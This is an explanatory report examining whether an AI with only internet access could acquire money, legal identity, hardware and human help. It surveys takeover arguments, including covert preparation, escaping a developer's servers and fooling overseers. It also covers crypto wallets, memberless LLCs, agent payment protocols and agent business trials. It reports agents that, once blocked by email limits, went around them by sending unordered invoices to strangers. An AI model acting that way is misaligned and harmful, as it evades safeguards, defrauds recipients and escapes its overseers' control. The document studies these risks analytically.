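# How an AI with only information access could obtain money, hardware and physical agency

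## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have no bodies, legal names or property. Since the 2000s, writers on AI safety, the field concerned with how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have argued that a sufficiently capable program would not stay that way for long. They say it could use an internet connection to earn or steal money, buy computing hardware, and pay or persuade people to do physical tasks. This would give it physical agency, the power to get things done in the physical world through people or machines.

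The argument usually comes up as an answer to a sceptic who asks how something without a body could be dangerous. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some people become rich or powerful with little more than a keyboard and a connection. They write software, trade, run companies by email, or break into other people's computers.
2. A mind more capable than theirs could do the same things better and faster.
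3. Money buys hardware, and it buys the labour of people who have hands.
4. So access to information is enough. An AI that can only read and send data could still end up with money, machines and people working for it.

The observation about people at keyboards is hard to dispute, but those people also had birth certificates, bank accounts, the ability to appear before a notary, and courts that would enforce their contracts. They did the work through a keyboard and relied on these other things to keep the proceeds. A program that takes their place is assumed to be more skilled, but it isn't a legal person, and the premises don't address that difference.

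The conclusion is also more modest than it can sound, because an AI that rents servers and pays couriers still depends on the people who run the power stations. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, describes a much more demanding condition called self-sufficient AI. Such systems would be so integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they could keep growing their own population if every human died.

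Each move in the argument is a conversion step, an action that turns one resource into another, such as skill into money or money into hired labour. Saying that an AI "could" take such a step doesn't specify how reliable or detectable the step would be. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Detectability is the chance that someone able to intervene notices the step in time to stop it or undo its gains, so a theft counts as undetected if the bank discovers it only after the money is unrecoverable. Low reliability can make detection more likely when failed attempts leave traces, as failed break-ins may, whereas a lost freelance bid mainly wastes time.

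An AI's starting endowment is what somebody supplied to it before it began, including accounts, cash, identity documents, computing time and human helpers. Much of the disagreement about the old argument is about this endowment.

### From one superhuman mind to millions of ordinary ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the claim in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that humans, who started with poor teeth and no claws, used intelligence to invent both money and guns. He suggests that people think intelligence is no match for either because the word reminds them of Einstein and his book-learning, rather than of humans compared with other animals.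 Saying that money beats intelligence, he writes, is to talk "as if mice used money". He also argues that charm and political cunning are products of the brain, so a machine with superhuman general ability would presumably have them too.

Yudkowsky would think the keyboard argument understates what an AI could do. His chapter lists AIs filing patents and making money on the stock market among its unreliable metaphors, because they use a human genius as the model for something that might differ from humans as humans differ from mice. Speed alone could create a large gap, because a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. In his own example, the AI orders custom DNA by post instead of trading stocks.

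The species comparison shows that intelligence can, over the long run, produce assets that nobody had before. It is a poor guide to how a single program would fare in its first month, because humans had hands and did their inventing in large numbers over many generations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more orderly form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarizes the relevant chapter, in which Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. Hacking would let the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Social manipulation would win human support and help the AI escape human control, and economic productivity would make money. The other three are strategizing, technology research and the amplification of the AI's own intelligence. An AI strong in one of these six areas might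 use it to build up the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI then prepares covertly while pretending to be friendly, so the scenario assumes from the start that the AI is hard to detect.

Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This makes the keyboard argument close to true by definition, since an AI that is better at making money than everyone else combined can make money. It remains uncertain whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the second point in a review of the book.

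People in the field recognized that the intermediate steps needed explaining. Also in 2014, MIRI published a *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which asked readers how an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, preferably using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. One reader proposed a chain of computer break-ins, in which each compromised machine provides passwords and software keys for breaking into more. Another suggested that the AI might simply run a very successful business. A third imagined it earning money from a hundred popular blogs and many freelance jobs under invented names.

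Other readers were unimpressed. One complained that the exercise just invited people to tell scary stories, since it didn't specify the level of technology or what the AI needs in order to run. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone.

The serious point in the parody is that by the time one machine can do arithmetic that well, other people's machines can too, so nobody gets rich by selling sums. "Better and faster" has to mean better and faster than the competition, and in a world with capable AI, some competitors will have it too. Bostrom avoids this problem by defining his AI as ahead of everyone. Anyone who makes a weaker assumption has to explain where the AI's advantage comes from.

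Holden Karnofsky's answer was numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, he restates Bostrom's list and then argues that the danger does not depend on it. He assumes an AI that can do more or less what a human working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. The rest comes from the fact that training such a system costs far more computing power than running it. Borrowing and adjusting figures from a report by Cotra, he supposes that training takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Then

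10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

Whoever trained the system could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is more than 1,000 times Google's staff and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Many of the copies might have the skills of highly paid workers such as software engineers or quantitative traders, and their earnings could pay for more hardware.

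The copies in this calculation run on the computing power that trained the model, which belongs to the developer or to whoever rents it out. The headline figure therefore assumes that the AIs start with access to an enormous amount of hardware. In the main scenario of Karnofsky's appendix, humans keep adding to that hardware by deploying AIs throughout the economy because doing so is profitable, and the AIs' remaining problem is to find property where nobody can shut them down.

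The appendix also describes a scenario in which cautious humans run only a few AIs, and this is the one that matches the numbered premises. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a handful of human allies, makes money and rents more servers. Karnofsky suggests that, from outside, this might look like some people renting machines to run trading strategies. He presents it all as a speculative example of how things might go. In this scenario, an AI with human-level skill has to get through the early steps with almost no help from other copies, because it can run large numbers of them only once those steps have worked.

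Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that humans would by default lose control of superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to sceptics that an AI that can use the internet can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, and that it could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people.

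Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that someone can exert physical force at a distance through other people, but the bosses built their empires before they were imprisoned. They arrived with lieutenants and a reputation, which a newly trained AI lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a language model whose output brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The model had no criminal empire behind it, but by their own description it was not trying to draw a crowd. The episode is therefore evidence that false text can move a crowd, and weaker evidence that a program could deliberately steer one.

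A Lawfare reviewer of the book listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not conclusively settled, including whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That question is much bigger than whether an AI could get money and a few employees. But an AI trying to overthrow humanity would need to get such resources early on, unless humans handed them over.

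These writers make much the same argument about AIs of very different ability. In 2008, Yudkowsky had in mind a gap between AI and humans like the one between species. Bostrom considers an AI that outdoes the rest of civilisation at something important. Karnofsky's argument needs only a great many copies of an AI that can do what a competent remote worker does. Yudkowsky and Soares write about superhuman AI, but human criminals already use the methods they describe, which are paying, tricking and blackmailing people.

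This affects what anyone can learn from experiments. Nobody can test the machine Bostrom describes, and a present-day system's failure at a freelance job is not evidence against his claim. Karnofsky's version is easier to test because it requires each copy to do roughly what a person at a computer does, which researchers can measure.

### What the AI starts with

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training sets. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips can support. Nobody can run it elsewhere without the file, so it matters a lot who holds the weights.

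A model by itself only turns input into output, mostly text into text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many actions in pursuit of a goal. An ordinary program connects the model to the tools. It gives the model the goal and a description of the situation, executes the command the model produces, and returns the result. This cycle repeats, possibly for hours, and allows a model that only generates text to bid for work or rent a server.

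Today, an AI would usually start as a model hosted by its developer, with its weights and every running copy on machines that the developer owns or rents. Such a model may have a huge amount of computing time and millions of people to talk to, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is really trapped. But the developer can read the logs and stop the machines. The model would have to put any money it made somewhere the developer could not reach. It would also have to either escape notice or arrange what Karnofsky calls "fakery", where everything looks to the developer like useful work.

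A model that holds its own weights can copy them to any adequate machine it controls, so no single owner can end it by shutting down a machine. In most other respects it is worse off. It has lost its free computing time and has to pay for chips or steal the use of them. If the model had to break out of its developer's servers to get the weights, that escape was a conversion step with its own chances of success and detection, and any account that begins with the AI already at large assumes that this step succeeded.

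An agent could also be launched by a human sponsor who then withdraws. The sponsor opens the accounts, puts in some cash, perhaps lends a name and address, starts the agent and stops intervening. This is the easiest starting position for the agent, and reaching it requires a willing person but no unusual capability. A researcher who sets everything up and then only watches puts an agent in the same position. The sponsor's name stays on the paperwork, though, so a bank or the police would have someone to contact.

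Karnofsky skips over the difference in a footnote. He says an AI could sign an agreement digitally and wire the funds from a bank account, but he doesn't say whose account it would be.

Suppose a researcher opens a bank account in her own name, deposits $1,000, gives an agent the login, and finds $1,500 in the account a month later. The agent has used its skill to make money, and repeating the trial fifty times would give her a decent estimate of how reliably it does so when it has an account. But the bank verified her legal identity, a check often called "know your customer", and never had to decide whether to accept the agent as a customer. The $1,500 is hers, she can withdraw it whenever she likes, and she has to explain any transfers that look odd to the bank's fraud team.

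So she has learned something about whether an agent can earn money, but nothing about whether a program without a sponsor could have opened the account or kept it. It would also be a mistake to conclude that an agent that can't open an account couldn't have earned the $500 if it had one. A test of the whole claim would have to give the agent only an internet connection, without the account, the cash or the name, and see whether it could obtain money that no human could simply take back.

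## How could software hold and spend money without a legal identity?

An AI without a sponsor to lend it an account would need somewhere to put money before it could freelance, trade or steal for it. That could be a bank account or card that a person opened, an account in a company's name, or a cryptographic wallet, which anyone with the right secret number can use.

### Accounts in the name of a person or a company

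A sponsor's bank account or card lets an agent buy almost anything, because almost every seller accepts ordinary money. The bank checks the sponsor's identity. In the United States, it must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account, then verify who they are. The bank can freeze the account if a payment looks wrong or a court orders it to, and the sponsor can cancel the card.

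Shops also run their own checks. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes an agent that had a payment card from the mathematician Hannah Fry but failed to buy 50 paperclips because it couldn't get past anti-bot checks.

A company can hold an account too, since the law lets companies own property, make contracts and sue in their own names. But banks generally ask who owns and runs a company before they accept it as a customer, so an officer with a passport takes the sponsor's place. Software may still make nearly all the decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that automated trading programs already move large sums with very little supervision. Nobody thinks of those programs as owning the money, because the accounts are in the names of people or companies.

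### Wallets

Bayern was interested in Bitcoin because it has no bank that could ask users for their names. The computers in the Bitcoin network keep a shared public record of transactions, called a blockchain. Anyone who holds a private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer of the coins that the key controls. Software called a wallet stores keys, signs transfers with them, and can generate a new key instantly without an identity check.

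Bayern imagined a program, something like a computer virus, that stores backup copies of people's data. Customers pay it in bitcoins, which it spends on the storage and processing it needs. He thought such a program could soon operate without special concessions from any country's law and might become "independently wealthy".

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that could pay for their own operation indefinitely without human help. They expect such systems to struggle with banks, because the systems have no human identity, and to rely instead on cryptocurrency wallets, which nobody can disable under the network's own rules.

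A program that holds the key to a wallet can't always move the money in it. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, but its price swings a lot, and payment systems for agents mostly use stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. A stablecoin exists inside a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds. The contracts for the two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, let the issuer block an address. The tokens remain visible there, but the key holder can't move them. Circle did this in August 2022 to addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where crypto came from. The GENIUS Act, a US law of 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful freezing orders.

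Anyone who can read a wallet's private key can spend the money in it. If a model runs on its developer's servers and keeps its key there, the developer can copy the key and move the funds. So a self-held wallet gives an AI money of its own only if the AI also has a machine that nobody else can inspect. Some commercial products don't leave the key with the agent. With the payment tools from Fireblocks, which looks after crypto for businesses, the agent signs through a vault that Fireblocks hosts. A company in that position can normally refuse to sign, much as a bank can decline a payment.

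### Turning crypto into ordinary money

Bayern's program can operate without banks only as long as its suppliers and customers deal in bitcoins. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to language models for crypto, and say some cloud providers now accept it too. Most other sellers want ordinary money, so someone has to convert the crypto, usually through a company such as Coinbase.

These exchanges are probably the strictest check on this route. In the United States and the European Union, they have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They usually hold customers' coins in their own wallets, so they can freeze a balance or withhold a deposit that came from an address linked to a theft. A customer needs a bank account to withdraw dollars, and the bank will have done its own identity check. Human criminals do manage to cash out stolen crypto despite these checks, but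 they often start with documents, bank accounts and accomplices.

American and European rules put duties on businesses that handle other people's crypto, but they don't require anyone to give a name before creating a wallet. Under 2019 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, a person who uses their own wallet to buy things for themselves is not a money transmitter and doesn't have a money transmitter's duties. In the EU, when a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a self-held wallet, the exchange has to assess whether the customer controls that wallet. The identity check therefore comes when the wallet's holder deals with a regulated business.

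All of these rules are written as if a person holds the key. An AI holding one would go unnoticed in the parts of the system where nobody checks identity, but it would have no legal identity to provide if asked for one.

### Payment systems built for agents

Since 2025, several companies have published payment protocols for agents. Only some of these protocols require the agent to have a principal, meaning a person or organization it acts for.

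Coinbase published x402 in May 2025. It is named after a code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required" and that never had a standard use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A program asks a server for something, such as a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached.
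4. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, in practice in USDC.

Fireblocks says the payer can be a browser, a script or an AI agent, and OpenSea's *x402 Micropayments* says an agent can pay without creating an account. So an x402 payment requires a valid signature and enough money, but not a human principal.

Companies still have some control over these payments. Circle runs two facilitators for x402, which it describes as a protocol for negotiating payments, and issues the USDC used to pay. It could block an agent's address without finding out who or what controlled it.

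According to Spark's *x402*, Coinbase had counted 69,000 active agents and 165 million x402 transactions by April 2026, worth about $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each. Software can evidently buy small digital services in large numbers, but these figures don't show how many of the agents had a sponsor who filled the wallet. Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures because, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an x402 payment looks exactly like any other USDC transfer of the same technical type on the blockchain.

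In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user gives the agent a signed permission called a mandate. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes two versions. A user who is present approves a particular basket of goods, while a user who will be absent approves a more general instruction with limits, such as buying a concert ticket for less than $100. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the signature comes from either the user's own credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider, and another company verifies the mandate before issuing a payment token.

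AP2 therefore requires a principal. But it doesn't change what card issuers and payment networks do, so the identity check on the underlying account has to confirm that the principal is a real person or company. Qu and colleagues cite both AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could make payments without human involvement. That is a fair description of x402, but with AP2 a human has to give permission beforehand.

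The card networks' schemes also begin with an existing customer. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarizes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token that stands in for the cardholder's card number. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a similar scheme for checkouts, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that the protocol's tokens expire and restrict the agent to a given amount, merchant and checkout session. In each case the agent spends the money of a customer whose bank has already checked their identity.

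### A company with no members

A wallet lets software pay for things, but it doesn't let software sign an enforceable lease or sue a client who won't pay. Bayern argued in his 2014 essay that American company law could give software these abilities, perhaps by accident. His idea uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts.

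In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out the argument in four steps. First, a person founds an LLC and becomes its only member. Second, the founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, and this agreement commits the company to act as a particular program determines. Third, the founder transfers any relevant property to the company. Fourth, the founder withdraws from the company.

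The last step is controversial because an LLC with no members would normally dissolve. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern noticed that the statute lists the rules an operating agreement can't override, and that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. He concluded that the agreement could remove the rule and the company could continue forever without members. It could own property, make contracts, hire a lawyer and open a bank account, all as directed by the software. One state allowing this would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

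Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks courts would refuse to let such a company continue. According to Bayern, Scherer bases his argument partly on how statutes define an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines it as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Bayern replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for cases where a company has no members but does not dissolve. Virginia's statute even covers a company that has no members when it begins.

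Bayern's reply deals with the definitions, but not with whether the statute was meant to let a company go without members forever. It may have been meant to allow this only for a while, perhaps while heirs settle an estate. Bayern conceded in 2014 that the missing 90-day rule might be an oversight. He and Scherer were both predicting what judges would do.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. He argues that a company would give an algorithm an identity, letting it trade and accumulate wealth without anyone realizing it was an algorithm. He expects such companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm has no body to catch or punish. He also says governments, especially in the United States, can't determine who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring companies to report their owners,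 but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Even if Bayern is right, his method starts with a human founder who has a legal identity and is willing to give the company away, so the AI would need such a person from the start. One founder might be enough, though. LoPucki notes that, on Bayern's account, an algorithm in control of one company could form others and put more algorithms in charge of them.

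Legal capacity also doesn't oblige a bank to accept the company as a customer, and if the bank asked who controlled the company, there would be no human to name. Bayern points out that an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongs, so a founder who negligently set a dangerous program loose could still be sued.

### The law on AI personality

Qu and colleagues write that legal systems do not recognize AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts typically look to developers, deployers or operators when it causes harm. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, although The Regulatory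 Review still listed that bill as pending in June.

A law that only denies personhood to AI does little against Bayern's idea, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. Bills introduced in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri Senate go further and would stop AI systems from serving as company officers or directors. The Ohio bill would also bar them from owning property or managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Missouri's would bar them from holding title to digital assets, according to Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. A rule about title would matter in a court deciding who should get the coins in a wallet, but it wouldn't stop the wallet's key from working.

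Qu and colleagues suggest that a limited form of legal personality might help victims, because they could sue an entity that held assets and could be required to carry insurance. They also see a danger that people would use it to avoid liability. They prefer to make an agent's funds subject to freezing or seizure, and to also keep the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable.

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, is considering a special type of company for AI. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft bill, says that an AI agent would manage the company, which would need no directors, executives or employees. It would still need a member, either a human or another company, to provide the capital. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could enter a 30-month trial, and each company would have to tell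 prospective business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The bill has to wait for the state legislature, which is due to return in January 2027.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed corporations that AI would own and operate, with human shareholders optional, according to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*. But Inc. Russia reports that the bill itself would require a human administrator to supervise even an automated company. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for checking the results.

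## Can an AI support itself by online work or business?

An AI with a wallet or a company still needs money to put into it. The most ordinary way to get money would be to do paid work, such as designing logos, since a client who receives good work on time may never ask who did it. But running a capable model costs money, so an agent can earn income and still lose money overall.

### The break-even condition

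Qu and colleagues express this as an inequality. An agent pays its own way over a period, such as a day or a week, when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue, the average over all the good and bad periods the agent might have. The terms on the right are its costs:

- C_inf is the cost of running the model itself, known as inference.
- C_tool pays for outside tools, such as a search service or another company's model.
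- C_cloud pays for the server and storage that the agent's program and files occupy.
- C_tx covers transaction fees. Qu and colleagues mean the fees on crypto payments, but a freelancer would have to add the marketplace's commission.
- C_retry is the cost of failures, such as model calls that the agent has to repeat.

The last term can easily be the largest. If clients accept one job in six, the fee for each accepted job has to cover the cost of that job and five rejected ones.

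An agent that earns enough on average can still run out of money between jobs. Suppose an agent spends $25 a day and lands a $600 job every three weeks on average. It meets the condition, because it spends only $525 in that time. But if it starts with $300, it runs out of money on day 12 unless it lands a job sooner. Whoever hosts the agent can also switch it off, however much money it has.

Qu and colleagues mention one agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. An agent with that revenue and that cost would just about support itself, but the two figures come from different systems. Qu and colleagues say there is no good benchmark that measures an agent's revenue and costs together. Most of the evidence covers only one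 or the other.

### Doing the work: the Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on whether agents can do work that people pay for comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI) (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it by paying freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, for samples of past work and adding some projects from elsewhere. After discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, data analysis and small games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

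An agent gets the client's brief and input files and produces its own version of the finished work. Human graders compare this with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid human's.

When the Remote Labor Index (RLI) came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the best score was about 16 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3 percent for the company's earlier Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project in 240. Fable 5 also leads the July version of Scale Labs' public RLI leaderboard. Stronger models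 have come out since, but none seems to have a published score.

Some of this increase probably comes from better working conditions. Agents in the first round had a budget of $30 per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that they also had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. In the latest round, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, if needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent criticized the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. Nobody has published a score for Fable 5 under the old conditions, so it's hard to say how much of the sixfold rise is due to the model.

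Even with a score of 16 percent, most of the work was unacceptable. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but up close the prongs were crude, and the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted it as finished. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

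An agent working for itself would also need to know which of its deliverables were good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an advanced agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It was tuned until it matched human graders on older models. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of projects, while human graders accepted 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in about the right order but accepted far too much of the newer models' work. An agent that relied on such a judge would send out a lot of bad work, believing it was good.

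Brand and Burnham, in their review for the research institute Epoch AI, argue that even a very high score on this kind of test wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job alone. The agent reads one fixed brief and hands in one set of files, with no client to question and no revisions to make. The brief contains everything the agent needs, because reviewers checked each project for completeness, and the agent doesn't have to consider company policies or half-explained priorities. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more of their tasks and spend more time planning and checking. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that require dealing with a client, such as tutoring or customer service. An agent supporting itself would have to find clients, agree prices and settle what each client wants, which somebody else has already done for the projects in the index.

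On the other hand, the index may understate what an agent could earn if it chose its own work. It favours projects whose results graders can see or hear, and it excludes some work that agents are relatively good at, such as behind-the-scenes website programming. In early 2026, on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark made up mostly of research and writing tasks, experts rated GPT-5.2 Pro's output as good as or better than a professional's 74 percent of the time, and models have improved since. But experts invented those tasks for the test, so the score doesn't show that anyone would pay for the output. Outsiders can't check much of the RLI, because 230 of its projects are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its benchmark directory, rates the RLI "Not enough info".

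Epoch has since run a more realistic test, using tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, and worse on open-ended ones like designing an informative experiment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a later round that included two newer models. None of the models she tested met the standard for an employee.

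### Running a business: the Bottleneck Labs trials

The start-up Bottleneck Labs has tested the part these benchmarks leave out by giving agents real money and telling them to make more. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the company's first trial, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had 24 hours to grow an existing small business, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had its own computer, an email address, $350 in a bank account and on a payment card, and unlimited use of the model.

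It made several useful changes to the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise it. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads through Apple and Meta. It then spent $99.50 on a service that supplies people to test apps, and set up the campaign to give the testers an incentive to buy the product, in effect paying people to become customers. It also changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and ended up giving it away.

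The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, although the agent's cash had fallen only by the cost of the test campaign.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven models from different developers, this time without an existing business. Each model got a computer, $300 in a bank account, a Stripe account for taking payments, an email address, and browsing tools designed to get past the tests that websites use to block bots. The models were told to make as much money as possible, starting immediately. Each run was planned to last 72 hours.

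Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from outsiders. The only payment was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' paid ads were viewed only 76 times in total, and only 11 real people visited their websites. Most of the agents also chose to spend most of their time paused, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents did build things to sell. One running on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that checked public software projects for problems, produced several free reports, and emailed them to the projects' owners. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it bought a subscription to another provider, which also blocked it. It then used Stripe to get around the limits, because Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who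 had ordered nothing. The Grok agent did the same on a smaller scale. The two agents' invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided them all.

A start-up ran these small trials itself and reported them on its own website. In the second, it ran each model only once, and it stopped the Qwen and Grok runs early. If every agent had a one-in-three chance of earning something in three days, all seven would fail about 6 percent of the time, so a success rate that high looks unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance, all seven would fail almost half the time, so the trial can't rule out that such agents occasionally succeed.

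There was also no human comparison. A person with $300, no reputation and three days might well earn nothing too, and many sound businesses take longer than that to find their first customer.

A newer project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, suggests that agents can sometimes make sales. It comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that gets AI agents to run real businesses, and it has models invent business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Its page lists online shops such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Eight of them had made 11 sales in total by December 2026, but all eight were losing money, between $18 and $503 each, so none met the break-even condition.

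### What platforms and customers noticed

Automated defences slowed the Bottleneck agents within hours, without having to detect that an AI was responsible. Email providers limit how much a new account can send because human spammers also send bulk email from new accounts. Bot checks on websites, like those that stopped Hannah Fry's agent from buying paperclips, work in a similar way.

Recipients also objected to the emails. The Grok agent had collected job seekers' addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and offered to rewrite their CVs. Several told it to stop. One asked in a public thread whether anyone else was getting the emails, which they said arrived about three times a day. Bottleneck Labs halted the Qwen run after recipients complained to the company about spam. If the company hadn't been watching, the invoices would presumably have continued until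 Stripe or an angry recipient intervened, and the trial can't show how long that would have taken.

Both agents turned to false invoices after reaching their email limits, which was an unwelcome side effect of the limits. An invoice for work that nobody ordered is more serious than an unwanted advertisement and more likely to lead someone to call their bank. Failed attempts at this kind of selling are easy to detect because each one arrives in a stranger's inbox.

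Some people were more willing to help. In the first trial, the agent asked the founder of a patient-support website for permission to promote the app on its forum, and he agreed. A bot check then stopped the agent from posting, so it asked him to post the message himself, and he agreed again. In the second trial, a programmer recommended the Qwen agent's service on social media in return for a free report. In both cases, the agent got further by approaching one person with something relevant to them than by sending thousands of emails.

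### Project Vend, where the customers were already there

Agents have done better as shopkeepers when someone else supplied the customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic considered the shop a good first test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources, because the business is so simple. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It sold some items for less than it had paid, and employees easily talked it into discounts.

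For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and most of the losses stopped. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it was becoming boring. After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. His company runs these machines, so he isn't neutral, but the change from the first phase is large enough that it probably reflects real improvement.

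Humans contributed to the businesses described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), although Fortune describes the idea as an AI running a business with no human input. By the time of the report, seven machines were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while Andon's staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Customers worked in the same building as the machine and could request products through the office messaging system, and many were probably curious about it.

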